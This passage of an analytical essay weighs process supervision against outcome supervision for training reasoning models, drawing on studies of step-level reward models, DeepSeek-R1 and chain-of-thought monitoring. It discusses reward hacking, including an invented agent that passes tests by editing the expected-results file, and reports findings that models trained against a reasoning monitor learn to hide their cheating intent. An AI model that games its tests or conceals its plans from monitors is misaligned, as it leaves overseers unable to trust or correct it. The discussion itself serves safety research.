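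The result is weaker evidence than the averages suggest. With reranking, the strict count is 2.1% for the outcome-trained policy and 0.5% for the imitating policy with a PRM, or about four and one solutions in 200. The lenient counts are about 46 and 13. The imitating policy does better on both counts, but the size of its lead depends heavily on whose judgement you accept.

When raters looked for the first mistake in the training solutions, where the final answer was often wrong, they agreed 92% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.915, though that figure is slightly inflated because the team had dropped raters who disagreed a lot. When raters judged solutions with correct answers, they agreed 87% of the time, but kappa fell to 0.34. Uesato and colleagues explain that a wrong answer usually comes from a clear-cut mistake, while a flaw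 in a solution with a correct answer can be subtle. This weakens the safety case, because human step labels are least reliable where checking the final answer can't reveal the flaw.

Some of the errors are obvious. Besides the problem about face masks, in which the policy concluded that there are two days in a day, Uesato and colleagues print five randomly selected errors from the outcome-trained policy. In one, a rower's boat leaks on the way to shore. The policy concludes that the boat has taken on 1.6 litres of water, then gives the correct final answer, 16. In another, it repeats for several lines that a class of thirty boys has three boys, but still reaches the correct total of 123 children. But in a third, the rater objected only to a blank line before the answer, and Uesato and colleagues would have marked the solution correct themselves.

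Another weakness of the comparison is that some of the outcome-trained policy's extra errors may reflect unfamiliar wording. The imitating policy had learned from solutions in the dataset's style, and the raters had a solution in that style in front of them. A cleaner test added outcome training to the imitating policy. Its final-answer error fell from 22.3% to 20.2%, while its trace error rose from 11.4% to 12.1%. Trace error moved in the direction Ought feared, but the rise was too small to be statistically significant.

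### Sounder reasoning from outcome labels

Another result from the same study complicates the case for step labels. The ORM was trained to predict, after every step, whether the solution would end in the right answer. Uesato and colleagues found that on 913 held-out steps, its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time but matched the outcome labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time.

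Suppose a solution is correct for four steps and goes wrong at the fifth. The outcome label marks all five steps "wrong" because the solution fails, while the human label marks the first four "correct". An ORM scoring the fourth step has no information about the later error, so you would expect its score to agree with the human label. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Uesato and colleagues found the same pattern on the last step alone, where the ORM has the complete solution and the two labels differ only if a right answer follows wrong reasoning. They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier to learn than working out the answer internally and checking it.

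They then used the ORM as the filter in expert iteration, keeping the solution it scored highest instead of every solution with the right answer. Trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%, and final-answer error from 16.6% to 13.8%. Apart from the five worked examples in the prompt, the only human input to this policy was final answers. When the team started from the imitating policy instead, training against the ORM gave nearly the same results as training against the PRM.

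This makes it hard to credit the sounder reasoning to process supervision itself. Uesato and colleagues conclude that low trace error requires process-based feedback or a reward model that emulates it, and supporters of process supervision can fairly say that the ORM helped because it had learned to check steps. But the safety argument relied on people endorsing the steps, and here no one had endorsed any of the steps the policy produced. If a reward model can learn to check steps from final answers alone, developers can get much of the benefit without paying people to label steps.

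I would not put too much weight on the fall to 5.5% either. By the strict count, which includes only errors that both raters saw, the policy trained against the ORM had slightly more trace errors than the one trained on final answers alone (2.6% against 2.1%). The improvement came entirely from errors that only one rater saw.

### Why mathematics is a favourable case

Uesato and colleagues concluded that outcome training probably does more to produce a sound process in maths than it would in other domains. A wrong step in maths usually ruins the answer, so rewarding right answers also favours right steps. In other settings, bad behaviour such as manipulating users can improve the result. They also acknowledged that GSM8K was too limited for studying certain safety problems.

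This caveat matters for the alignment tax. The negative tax was found in mathematics, where good steps and good outcomes rarely conflict, so a method that insists on good steps can also score better on outcomes. Safety researchers worry about domains where manipulation or cheating can raise the outcome score. If process supervision prevents the cheating, it gives up that gain, so experiments that rank methods by outcome score should show a positive tax in those domains unless better credit assignment makes up the loss.

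Later work supports the view that mathematics is unusual. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to check both answers and reasoning on a set of MATH problems, and found that the two were almost always both right or both wrong. The paper attributes this to the large number of possible answers, which makes it hard to reach the right one by invalid reasoning. It then tested models on choosing the better of two responses and writing a critique to explain the choice. A model can pick the better response half the time by guessing, and the models often chose correctly but gave a flawed critique.

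Multiple-choice questions have the same weakness. In an example from *ContextRL* (2026), a paper on training models that read images, a model picked the correct option on a physics question about two pairs of magnets, but it reasoned that the first pair attracted each other when the picture showed two south poles facing each other. A reward for the right option would have reinforced that reasoning. *Gazal-R1* (2025) describes a medical model whose reinforcement learning used only multiple-choice questions, and warns that the model could learn to pick the right letter without mastering the clinical logic. In medicine that is a safety problem in the ordinary sense, since a doctor may act on the explanation as well as the answer.

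Researchers disagree about how often models reach right answers through unsound steps in mathematics. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) treats such cases as common enough to make outcome supervision inadequate there. The reported frequency probably depends on which models researchers test and how strictly they grade. The paper also compares a PRM with a reward model that grades whole solutions against a written rubric, and concludes that the rubric is better suited to reducing these false positives. So scoring each step may not be the best tool even when sound reasoning is the only goal.

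Soundness can also require that the reasoning include what is needed to reach the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) includes a test of whether a separate verifier model can predict the answer from the question and the reasoning. Reasoning with no false statements could still fail this test if it left out a necessary step. Neither the trace errors that Uesato and colleagues counted nor the accuracy that Lightman and colleagues reported would reveal the omission.

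### A correct step and a safe step

However, even a PRM that measured correctness perfectly would not measure safety. The PRM800K labellers judged whether a step was correct, reasonable and useful. Those criteria are enough for algebra, because a line of algebra has no effects outside its solution.

An agent that acts on a computer is different. Imagine that a developer asks one to make a program pass its tests, and it reasons as follows:

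1. The tests compare the program's output with a file of expected results.
2. I have permission to edit that file.
3. If I replace its contents with the program's current output, every test will pass.

All three statements are true and easy to verify, and each makes progress towards passing the tests. A grader who applied only a maths labeller's standards would mark them positive. But the plan is a way of cheating, and to reject it the grader has to ask what the developer wanted the tests for. The sentence about two days in a day, by contrast, is false but harmless. Correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, although in many tasks a careful supervisor will care about both.

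A defender of process supervision could reply that step labels don't have to measure correctness. The labelling instructions already included the phrase "appropriate in context", and a developer could write others that ask about honesty or permission. A model that can learn one human standard from step labels might learn another. For safety, I think the OpenAI result is best read as evidence that a reward model can learn detailed human judgements about steps. But the team had an answer key to help them find the PRM's mistakes. There is no answer key for unsafe plans that look fine, so a safety team would need another way to find the steps its reward model wrongly approves.

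Another objection, raised in *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, is that a written step is the outcome of computation the supervisor can't see. If an AI thinks privately for an hour and then prints a proposal, a grader who rewards the proposal also rewards the thinking that led to it, including any thinking about what the grader likes to read. The essay accepts that this trains the AI to propose steps that look better than they are, but says careful audits would limit the effect. It also presents as plausible Karnofsky's answer that flattering a grader is not the sort of behaviour that leads to an AI escaping human control.

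The essay's forecast for the alignment tax is far more pessimistic than OpenAI's. It predicts that once AI systems are powerful enough for safety to matter most, the tax will be very large and possibly infinite, meaning that an AI supervised this way might be unable to do anything significant. This forecast assumes future systems that learn and plan rather like a human brain, and the essay allows that it may not apply to language models. It doesn't contradict the result on MATH, because the two concern very different systems, but it shows that a gain on competition problems can settle little about the tax that safety researchers had in mind.

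### Whether fewer reasoning errors are themselves a safety gain

The objection so far depends on accuracy and safety being separate. One reply is that they overlap, and that a model that makes fewer reasoning errors is safer for that reason alone. This is true of many ordinary uses. For example, a student who is given the right answer with a wrong explanation learns the wrong thing. Uesato and colleagues add the example of question answering, where a user can hardly rely on a correct answer without seeing the sources that support it.

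Uesato and colleagues also let the system decline to answer when its reward model gave the chosen solution a low score. With the imitating policy and a PRM, declining 30% of the questions cut the error on the rest from 14.1% to 2.7%, roughly a fivefold reduction, compared with a threefold reduction for the outcome-trained policy. Giving fewer wrong answers in this way is a safety benefit in the ordinary sense used in engineering and medicine. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a reward model can estimate its confidence better when the steps are more reliable, though they say this needs further study.

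The benefit may not generalize well to other kinds of problems. When the team tested the policies on pre-algebra problems from MATH, which they had not trained on, final-answer error was between 60% and 70% for all of them, with no noticeable trend by type of supervision. Choosing solutions with the PRM gave 67.7%, against 67.6% for a majority vote. The team did not report trace error on these problems, so the reasoning may have been sounder than one would infer from the final answers.

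The reply therefore succeeds for reliability. It does less to address the danger that led Ought and Anthropic to favour process supervision, that a competent system would get results by means nobody wanted. Better reasoning doesn't make such a system less dangerous, and may make it more effective. The trace errors in GSM8K are at most a mild version of that danger. *ContextRL* calls earning reward for a right answer with bad reasoning behind it reward hacking, and the label is defensible. But the policy still gave the answer its designers wanted, and it had no opportunity to tamper with the answer key or mislead whoever read the result.

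Counting every gain in reliability as a gain in safety would also make the term too broad, since nearly all progress in AI reduces some kind of error. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues for techniques that steer models away from dangerous behaviour while making them more capable. But it also warns against "safetywashing", or presenting gains in capability as gains in safety, and says robust techniques of the kind it supports are practically absent. By that standard, the OpenAI experiment showed the gain in capability, but its setting included no dangerous behaviour to steer a model away from.

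## The challenge from reasoning models trained on final answers

The gain OpenAI reported in 2023 was over one alternative, the outcome reward model of the time. From late 2024, developers made much larger gains on harder mathematics with a simpler kind of outcome supervision, in which a program checks the final answer and nothing scores the steps. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had tried process reward models and abandoned them.

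### Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero on answers alone

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters and skipped the usual stage of training it to imitate worked solutions. They suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover, a worry close to Jeremy Kahn's objection about Move 37. They prompted the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own pair of markers, and put no other constraint on the reasoning.

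The reward had two parts with equal weight. A response earned the accuracy reward if its final answer matched the key or, for programming problems, if its code passed a set of tests. It earned the format reward if it put the reasoning between the required markers. Neither part depended on the content of the reasoning.

The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares responses to the same question with each other. The policy writes a group of responses, 16 in this case, and the i-th response, with reward rᵢ, gets the *advantage*

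Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The algorithm also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalises the policy for drifting from a reference copy.

In an invented group of four responses, all four follow the format and earn 1 point, and only the first has the right answer, which earns it another. The rewards are 2, 1, 1 and 1, with a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. The right response gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The format point has no effect here because every response earned it. If three of the four had been right, each right response would have got 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73, so a right answer gets a larger advantage when it is rarer.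 If all four had been right, or all four wrong, the policy would have learned nothing from the group.

Each response has a single advantage, which applies to everything in it. If the right answer in the example came after a false statement that didn't affect it, training would make the false statement more likely along with the rest. This is the weakness that Uesato and colleagues measured with the trace error. The method makes up for its crude feedback with volume. Each training step used 16 responses to each of 32 questions, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, so a program graded about 5.3 million responses, whereas OpenAI's labellers had covered 75,000 solutions. Over millions of attempts, a reasoning step that usually ruins the answer will tend to disappear, but a bad one that rarely affects the answer may persist.

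### How well it worked

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has 15 problems, each with a number as its answer. During training, R1-Zero's average accuracy on the 2024 exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem. Majority voting over several attempts, also called self-consistency, brought it to 86.7%.

R1-Zero also solved 95.9% of the 500 MATH problems that Lightman and colleagues had set aside for evaluation, again with one attempt each. OpenAI's PRM had reached 78.2% on them by choosing among 1,860 attempts per problem. The comparison is unfair to the PRM because the two projects used base models from different generations. But a developer choosing a method in 2025 would have seen both scores and known that the PRM had needed a million human labels.

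DeepSeek-V3 is a closer comparison because DeepSeek trained it from the same base model by more conventional methods. It scored 39.2% on the AIME, about half of R1-Zero's result. The difference shows how much reinforcement learning on checked answers added, but it doesn't show that step rewards would have added less, since neither model used them.

One possible flaw in the result is that the base model had been trained on web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models, and might have picked up their style of reasoning. Guo and colleagues therefore repeated the method on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematical model released before OpenAI's first reasoning model. It scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME and 18.1% on the 2025 exam, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the standard version. The gains are smaller, but they can't have come from copying a reasoning model.

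The method seems to need a capable model to start from. DeepSeek first tried it on general-purpose models of 7 and 16 billion parameters. Their responses grew longer and more repetitive, but their results on the AIME did not meaningfully improve. Lambert reports in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* that this kind of training became viable only with leading models from about 2024 onwards. This may partly explain why outcome training had produced no such jump for Uesato and colleagues in 2022.

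### Why DeepSeek gave up on process reward models

In a supplement to the paper, under "Unsuccessful Attempts", Guo and colleagues give three reasons for abandoning PRMs. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to decide whether a given step is correct, since automatic labelling may not be good enough and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, a policy trained against a learned PRM will "inevitably" learn to hack it, so the team has to keep retraining the PRM, which takes computing power and complicates the process.

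The first reason applies more to DeepSeek's models than to OpenAI's generator, which had been trained to write short solutions with one step per line. The labelled solutions in OpenAI's experiment had about 11 steps each. DeepSeek's finished model, R1, wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning on a set of 2024 competition problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. Much of this text consists of trying an approach, doubting it and starting again. In an example from R1-Zero's training, the model squares both sides of an equation, rearranges the result, then writes "Wait, wait" and goes back to the beginning.

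This kind of reasoning also fits badly with how Lightman and colleagues scored a solution, by multiplying the probabilities that its steps are correct. If the PRM rates one wrong step at 0.05, the solution's score cannot exceed 0.05, even if the model soon corrects the mistake and solves the problem. A developer could devise a more forgiving rule, but would first have to decide how to score a mistake that the model later corrects.

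Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, used this difficulty to argue for outcome rewards. Their model, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out in the same week as R1. They argue that penalising wrong steps would discourage useful exploration, because a model needs practice at recovering from mistakes to solve hard problems. They say that rewarding the final answer lets the model learn from the whole attempt. They used neither a PRM nor a value function (a learned estimate of how well an unfinished attempt will turn out), and reported 77.5% on the AIME.

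The argument is good as far as performance goes, but it assumes that wrong turns are harmless once the model has recovered from them. That is true of scratch work in algebra, but an agent that can delete files or send messages may do damage before it corrects itself.

DeepSeek's evidence on PRMs is thinner than its evidence on R1-Zero. The supplement gives no scores for the failed experiments and doesn't describe the PRM or how the team labelled its training data. Guo and colleagues also warn that their failures do not show that PRMs cannot produce good reasoning models. They acknowledge that a PRM is good at reranking finished responses and at guiding a search, which is the use OpenAI had tested, but say that in large-scale reinforcement learning the benefit was small compared with the extra computation.

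DeepSeek also rejected outcome reward models (ORMs), for the same fear of reward hacking, so R1-Zero did not reverse OpenAI's result. OpenAI showed in 2023 that a reward model that scored steps was better at choosing among solutions than one that scored answers, whereas DeepSeek trained a policy in 2025 without any learned reward model. When an answer key exists, developers can check answers against it and don't need a model to predict whether they are right. The 2023 comparison used an ORM as the alternative to process supervision, so it left out direct answer checking, the form of outcome supervision that later proved most useful.

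### What OpenAI has disclosed about o1

OpenAI had released a reasoning model, o1, four months before R1. The company had argued for process supervision in 2023, so whether o1 used it matters for the claim that developers would adopt the method. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes o1's abilities to large-scale reinforcement learning that teaches the model to use its chain of thought productively. Performance rose steadily with more training and more time to think. The announcement does not specify whether the reward depended on final answers, reasoning steps or both.

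OpenAI discloses that it used a learned reward model with o1 at test time. On the 2024 AIME, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, 83% by majority vote over 64 attempts, and 93% when a "learned scoring function" reranked 1,000 attempts. A related model used the same kind of function, along with test cases, to choose which programs to submit in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. It scored 213 points, where random choice would have averaged 156. OpenAI does not say whether the function is derived from the 2023 PRM or judges whole solutions.

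OpenAI also wrote that it could not "train any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought", because it wanted to monitor the hidden reasoning for signs of trouble. This rules out process supervision in which graders reward steps for good behavior, but would still allow them to reward steps for being mathematically correct.

Outsiders guessed at how o1 worked. *o1 a technical primer*, an article on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, states that "we don't know exactly how o1 works". Nathan Lambert first supposed that OpenAI rewarded each step in training and used a step-level verifier to search for good continuations at test time. In late 2024, he argued the opposite in *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects. In this account, o1 learned from a large set of problems with checkable answers, with no reward for intermediate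 steps. Where the model kept failing, another language model would find where the reasoning went wrong and suggest how to continue.

Lambert admitted that such corrections are "in spirit very close to process rewards", and he thought OpenAI might have used process rewards to create early training examples. So even if his second account is right, OpenAI may have checked some reasoning steps when training o1. In his later book chapter, Lambert names o1 and R1 as the first models to use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards successfully. He is well placed to judge, since he worked on the project that coined the term, but OpenAI did not confirm in its announcement of o1 that it used this method.

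The public record on later models is just as uneven. Lambert lists 26 notable technical reports on reasoning models from 2025, none from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. He says that the whole industry took up this kind of training soon after R1, and that most setups for mathematics and code use no learned reward model. The reports support him for the developers who publish their methods, most of whom also release their models' weights. Outsiders mostly have to infer which rewards were used to train reasoning at the three American companies, whose models include some of the most capable.

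### A theorem about learning from outcomes

The success of answer-checking is puzzling if credit assignment is as hard as the case for PRMs supposed. Training improves the individual steps even though a response of 9,000 tokens gets only one number. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) offers a mathematical explanation. It shows that, under certain conditions, learning from outcomes alone takes little more data than learning from a reward for every step.

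Suppose that a task takes H steps, that each step has a true reward, and that the outcome is the sum of these rewards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Under process supervision the learner sees every term of the sum, and under outcome supervision only the total. A learner with only the totals can still look for the step rewards that best explain them, by choosing the reward function whose sums come closest to the recorded outcomes. The theorem bounds the error this learner makes when it uses that function to estimate the value of some policy π:

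error ≲ H^(3/2) × √( C × log(|R|/δ) / n ).

Here n is the number of recorded attempts, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. The symbol ≲ means that the inequality holds up to a constant factor. If H doubles, the learner needs up to eight times as many attempts for the same guarantee. This increase is substantial, but it grows as a power of H rather than exponentially, which is what "up to polynomial factors" means.

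The crucial quantity, C, measures how well the recorded attempts cover the behaviour of π. For each situation and each action available in it, we divide the probability that π gets there and takes that action by the probability that the policy that produced the data does so. C is the largest of these ratios. For example, a task might have 20 steps with two options each, where earlier choices don't change the later situations. If the data come from a policy that chooses at random, and π always takes the first option, the ratio at every step is 1 / 0.5, so C = 2. But the random policy follows the whole path of π only once in 2²⁰ attempts, about once in a million. Jia and colleagues prove that coverage of single steps is enough for outcome supervision. Outcome supervision had looked exponentially harder than process supervision because a simple analysis seems to require coverage of whole paths.

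In the setting of the theorem, what can happen after a given situation doesn't depend on how the attempt reached it, so the same early steps occur with many different continuations. If a learner overvalues an early step and undervalues a later one by the same amount, the total will be right for attempts that combine those two steps, but the errors will show up in other combinations.

That condition holds in board games, but much less obviously in written reasoning. When a language model chooses its next token, its situation is the entire text so far, so no two different texts lead to the same situation. In a passage on a related training method, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that step coverage then reduces essentially to coverage of whole paths. If the 20 choices in the example were words, C would be about a million, and the guarantee would be too loose to explain why R1-Zero learned as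 well as it did. Process supervision has the same coverage problem in the worst case, so the theorem doesn't imply that it would do better.

Jia and colleagues conclude that any advantage of process supervision in experiments probably comes from limitations of the algorithms, not because outcomes fundamentally lack the necessary information. Hunter Lightman had made a similar guess when he told the OpenAI Forum that much more data might close the gap between his two reward models. R1-Zero's success is consistent with this view, but it can't confirm Jia and colleagues' theorem because it is a single training run that doesn't meet the theorem's conditions.

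The assumption that matters most for safety is that the outcome reward is the sum of the step rewards. Under this assumption, a step is worth whatever it contributes to the outcome, so it can't be both objectionable and useful. In Uesato and colleagues' face mask example, a solution contains an absurd step and still earns full marks, which breaks the assumption if human judgement sets the step rewards. The theorem shows that a learner can learn from outcomes which steps lead to success, but it may not learn which steps a supervisor would approve.

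The paper's second result concerns a step's *advantage*, which here means how much the step raises the expected outcome compared with what a given policy would do on average at that point. Jia and colleagues prove that these advantages can serve as step rewards, and that a policy which maximises them also maximises the outcome. A developer can estimate them by running the task to the end many times from each point, without asking anyone to judge the step. A PRM built this way is therefore still outcome supervision, applied step by step. It may speed up learning, but it gives no reason to think that people would endorse what the policy learns.

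### Where a right answer is not enough

The strongest evidence against relying on final answers comes from DeepSeek itself. In November 2025, ten months after the R1 paper, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) reported that rewarding final answers had taken models to the top of competitions that grade only answers but did not guarantee sound reasoning. A proof also has no final answer to check, because the theorem is given in advance and the model supplies only the reasoning. Models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and often judged flawed proofs to be valid.

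The team therefore trained a language model as a verifier. They collected 17,503 competition problems that require proofs, generated candidate proofs, and had mathematicians score a sample of them: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. The verifier had to list the problems it found in a proof and then score it. Its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the expert's.

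Because this reward depended only on the score, a verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right low score while citing errors that weren't there, much as a model can reach a right answer through wrong reasoning. Shao and colleagues had experts grade the verifier's criticisms and trained a "meta-verifier" on the grades. When the verifier's reward also depended on whether its criticisms were real and justified the score, the average quality of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier made the quality measurement, so it isn't independent, but this is a small example of feedback on reasoning improving the reasoning without making the scores less accurate.

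The next stage trained a proof-writing policy against the verifier. The policy had to assess its own proof as well, and its reward (for a response in the required format) was

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment).

If a proof is fatally flawed and scores 0, a policy that rates it as fatally flawed and explains the flaw correctly receives 0.24, while one that rates it as perfect receives nothing. The highest reward still goes to a correct proof that the policy rates as correct, so the reward encourages finding and repairing errors before finishing.

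With a large amount of computation at test time, the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the proofs. The system kept a pool of proofs for each problem, ran 64 verifications of each proof, and rewrote the best ones until one passed every check or it reached 16 rounds. The hardest olympiad problems remained difficult for it.

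These results show that rewarding reasoning can work at the level of the best human competitors, but not how much it adds, because Shao and colleagues did not train a matching model on final answers alone. Their model outscored OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category on 91 proof problems, but their own verifier graded the proofs, and the models differ in many ways besides their rewards.

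The verifier gives one score to a whole proof, as an ORM does, so it is not strictly a process reward model. But the score depends on whether the steps are sound, much like the whole-solution labels that Lightman and colleagues took from their large PRM. In mathematics without answer keys, the distinction between process and outcome becomes less clear, because a sound process is the outcome the developer wants.

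This project addressed two of DeepSeek's earlier objections to PRMs. Grading whole proofs avoids having to define a step. To judge correctness at scale, the team ran the verifier many times on each new proof and used the meta-verifier to check the errors it reported. By the last two rounds of training, they no longer needed human labels. They still had to retrain the verifier as the policy improved, which Guo and colleagues had counted against PRMs, but the extra work was worthwhile here because there was no easy alternative.

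Long tasks on a computer pose a related problem. A test suite can judge a finished program, but Guo and colleagues report that slow evaluations kept them from applying much reinforcement learning to software engineering. R1 solved 49.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3. That gain is small compared with the one on the AIME. An agent that works for hours before anyone runs the tests gets one reward for thousands of decisions, so the argument about credit assignment should be strongest there. R1's results suggest a gap that step rewards might fill, but they don't show that step rewards would fill it.

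### What is left of the case from performance

The performance claim now needs a qualification about training that it lacked in 2023. OpenAI's finding still stands for choosing among finished solutions, which DeepSeek agrees PRMs do well. But R1-Zero and Kimi k1.5 show that training a policy on problems with checkable answers can produce strong results without process supervision, and DeepSeek found that it wasn't worth the computation. A carefully controlled comparison might still favour step rewards, but because developers can now get excellent results without them, anyone who claims they are better for training has to show it.

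DeepSeek's figures also provide some evidence that making reasoning readable can lower performance. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and the reward that discouraged this in R1 slightly lowered performance. R1, which DeepSeek had also trained on examples of conversational reasoning, scored higher than R1-Zero on the AIME (79.8% against 77.9%) but lower on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%). The two models differ in several stages of training, so these gaps may overstate or understate the effect of making reasoning readable.

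The adoption claim has fared worse. Its premise that developers choose whatever performs best seems to have been right, but among developers who publish their methods, that choice has been verifiable rewards. Stuhlmüller and Byun had feared that outcome-based training would win in much this way. Proofs are the exception so far, as the rule of thumb from Uesato and colleagues would predict, because they lack a reliable outcome measure. Guo and colleagues similarly write that pure reinforcement learning depends on a reliable verifier, which tasks such as writing don't have. Forecasting and policy advice, which Ought cared about most, don't have one either, so performance could still give developers a reason to supervise process there.

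None of this refutes the legibility claim or the incentive claim, because neither was about benchmark performance. An AIME score doesn't show how many of the right answers followed from sound steps. If anything, the invalid proofs that Shao and colleagues found in models trained on final answers support the view that outcome rewards leave reasoning unsound where no one checks it. The incentive claim concerns tasks where a model can earn reward by gaming the outcome. On an exam with a hidden answer key, the only way to earn the accuracy reward is to produce the right answer, so R1-Zero's success there is little evidence of what such training does when cheating is possible. A method could lose on benchmarks because it prevents cheating.

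## The opposing safety view that reasoning should not be rewarded at all

Some safety researchers would rather leave a model's written reasoning alone and use it as evidence of what the model may do than correct it, as process supervision does. A model that is about to cheat may write down its plan first, and an overseer who reads the plan can intervene. If training penalises such plans, the model may stop writing them down and cheat anyway. On this view, rewarding reasoning steps to improve performance could make AI systems harder to oversee, the opposite of the side effect that OpenAI hoped for in 2023.

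### Why unrewarded reasoning might reveal intentions

OpenAI took this position when it released o1 in September 2024. Its announcement suggested that the model's hidden reasoning might let the company "read the mind" of the model, and might one day show whether the model was manipulating a user. This assumed that the reasoning was *legible*, meaning that people could follow it, and *faithful*, meaning that it matched how the model reached its answer. OpenAI also said the model needed the freedom to express its thoughts unaltered, so the company could not train policy compliance or user preferences onto them. In May 2023, OpenAI had recommended process supervision because it trains models to produce reasoning that people endorse.

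*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) gives the fullest statement of the argument. It is a position paper with contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and several other organisations. A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system that reads a model's reasoning and flags anything suspicious, so that the developer can block the response, replace it or look more closely. Reasoning is *monitorable* to the extent that a monitor can use it to detect misbehaviour.

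Korbak and colleagues distinguish two kinds of written reasoning. When an ordinary chatbot is prompted to think aloud, its reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as everything else it writes. A reasoning model's chain of thought is more like the network's internal activations. Training on outcomes shapes it only through its effect on the final answer, so it may contain things that training would punish in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave. Korbak and colleagues list phrases that researchers have found in the reasoning of misbehaving models, including "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage".

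A model might still leave its most harmful reasoning out of what it writes. Those who oppose rewarding reasoning reply that on hard tasks the model may have to write it down, because of how information moves through a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all leading language models. Information flows only from earlier layers to later ones, so a late layer's result can reach an early layer only if the model writes a token and then reads it.

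Suppose a network has 100 layers, each able to do one operation, and a task takes 1,000 operations, each depending on the result of the one before. The model then needs at least ten passes through the network, with written text carrying the intermediate results between them. Korbak and colleagues conclude that transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks. They add that people can understand the chain of thought "by default", because pretraining on human text gives models a strong tendency to use words as people do.

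The text has to carry some of the reasoning, but the incriminating part could be short enough to stay inside the network. Korbak and colleagues also call it an open question whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. A model probably does need difficult reasoning to steal its own weights unnoticed. But as people trust AI systems with higher-stakes tasks, a harmful action may take no more reasoning than a harmless one. In such cases a monitor depends on the model's tendency to write out its reasoning, which training can remove.

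### How a penalty on reasoning could hide cheating

The invented agent that could cheat on its tests by editing the file of expected results shows how this might happen. Suppose that it passes 30% of the time by honest work and every time by editing the file. Passing earns 1 point. A monitor reads the agent's reasoning and deducts 0.5 if the agent writes that it will edit the file. The average rewards are:

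| What the agent does | Reward for passing only | Reward for passing, with the monitor's penalty | Monitor's penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Cheats and writes down the plan | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Cheats without writing down the plan | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If training rewards an agent only for passing tests, it favours cheating but gives the agent no reason to hide it, so a monitor kept out of training can catch it. Adding a penalty for reasoning that reveals cheating makes it most rewarding to cheat without mentioning it. With the penalty alone, the agent gains nothing by cheating but also has no reason to do the work, so a developer would have to reward good steps as well.

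The problem in this example comes from combining a reward for outcomes with a penalty on reasoning. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* wrote that process-based and outcome-based supervision "are fine in isolation, but they should not be mixed". The commenter added that process supervision is safe by itself only if training reinforces each step independently of what happens in later steps. Otherwise the model can still learn to take an innocent-looking step now because it makes a rewarded one possible later.

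The example also assumes that the agent can cheat without writing down the plan and that the monitor sees only the reasoning. A monitor that also saw the edit to the file could penalise silent cheating. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how often models learn to conceal a plan. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that with enough training against a monitor of their reasoning, models can learn to hide their intent while continuing to cheat.

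Korbak and colleagues cite that finding when they name direct supervision of reasoning as a threat to monitorability. Their definition of process supervision covers rewards for valid steps, as in the work of Lightman and colleagues, but also rewards for shorter reasoning, a certain style or avoiding offensive content. These rewards may not be equally risky. Rewarding a model for looking well-behaved gives it an obvious reason to hide a plan to cheat, which it would have little reason to do if it were rewarded for correct algebra.

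### A change of mind, or a disagreement that was always there

The researchers associated with the two views overlap. Bowen Baker, a senior author of the position paper, also co-wrote *Let's Verify Step by Step*, as did John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever, who endorsed the position paper. Geoffrey Irving co-wrote both the position paper and the 2022 DeepMind study of process and outcome feedback.

This overlap suggests that the field changed its mind, and a commenter argued as much when the paper appeared on the Alignment Forum. In the forum discussion of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, the commenter recalled a consensus among safety researchers "a couple of years ago" that process-based reinforcement learning should have priority, quoted Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI in support, and gave three reasons why the idea had gone out of fashion:

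- Outcome-based training seemed to perform better, and there is little point in advocating a method that can't compete.
- Outcome-based training had not yet produced the opaque reasoning that supporters of process supervision feared.
- Outcome-based training was causing plenty of reward hacking, but the hacking was fairly easy to see in the chain of thought, as long as nobody trained against it.

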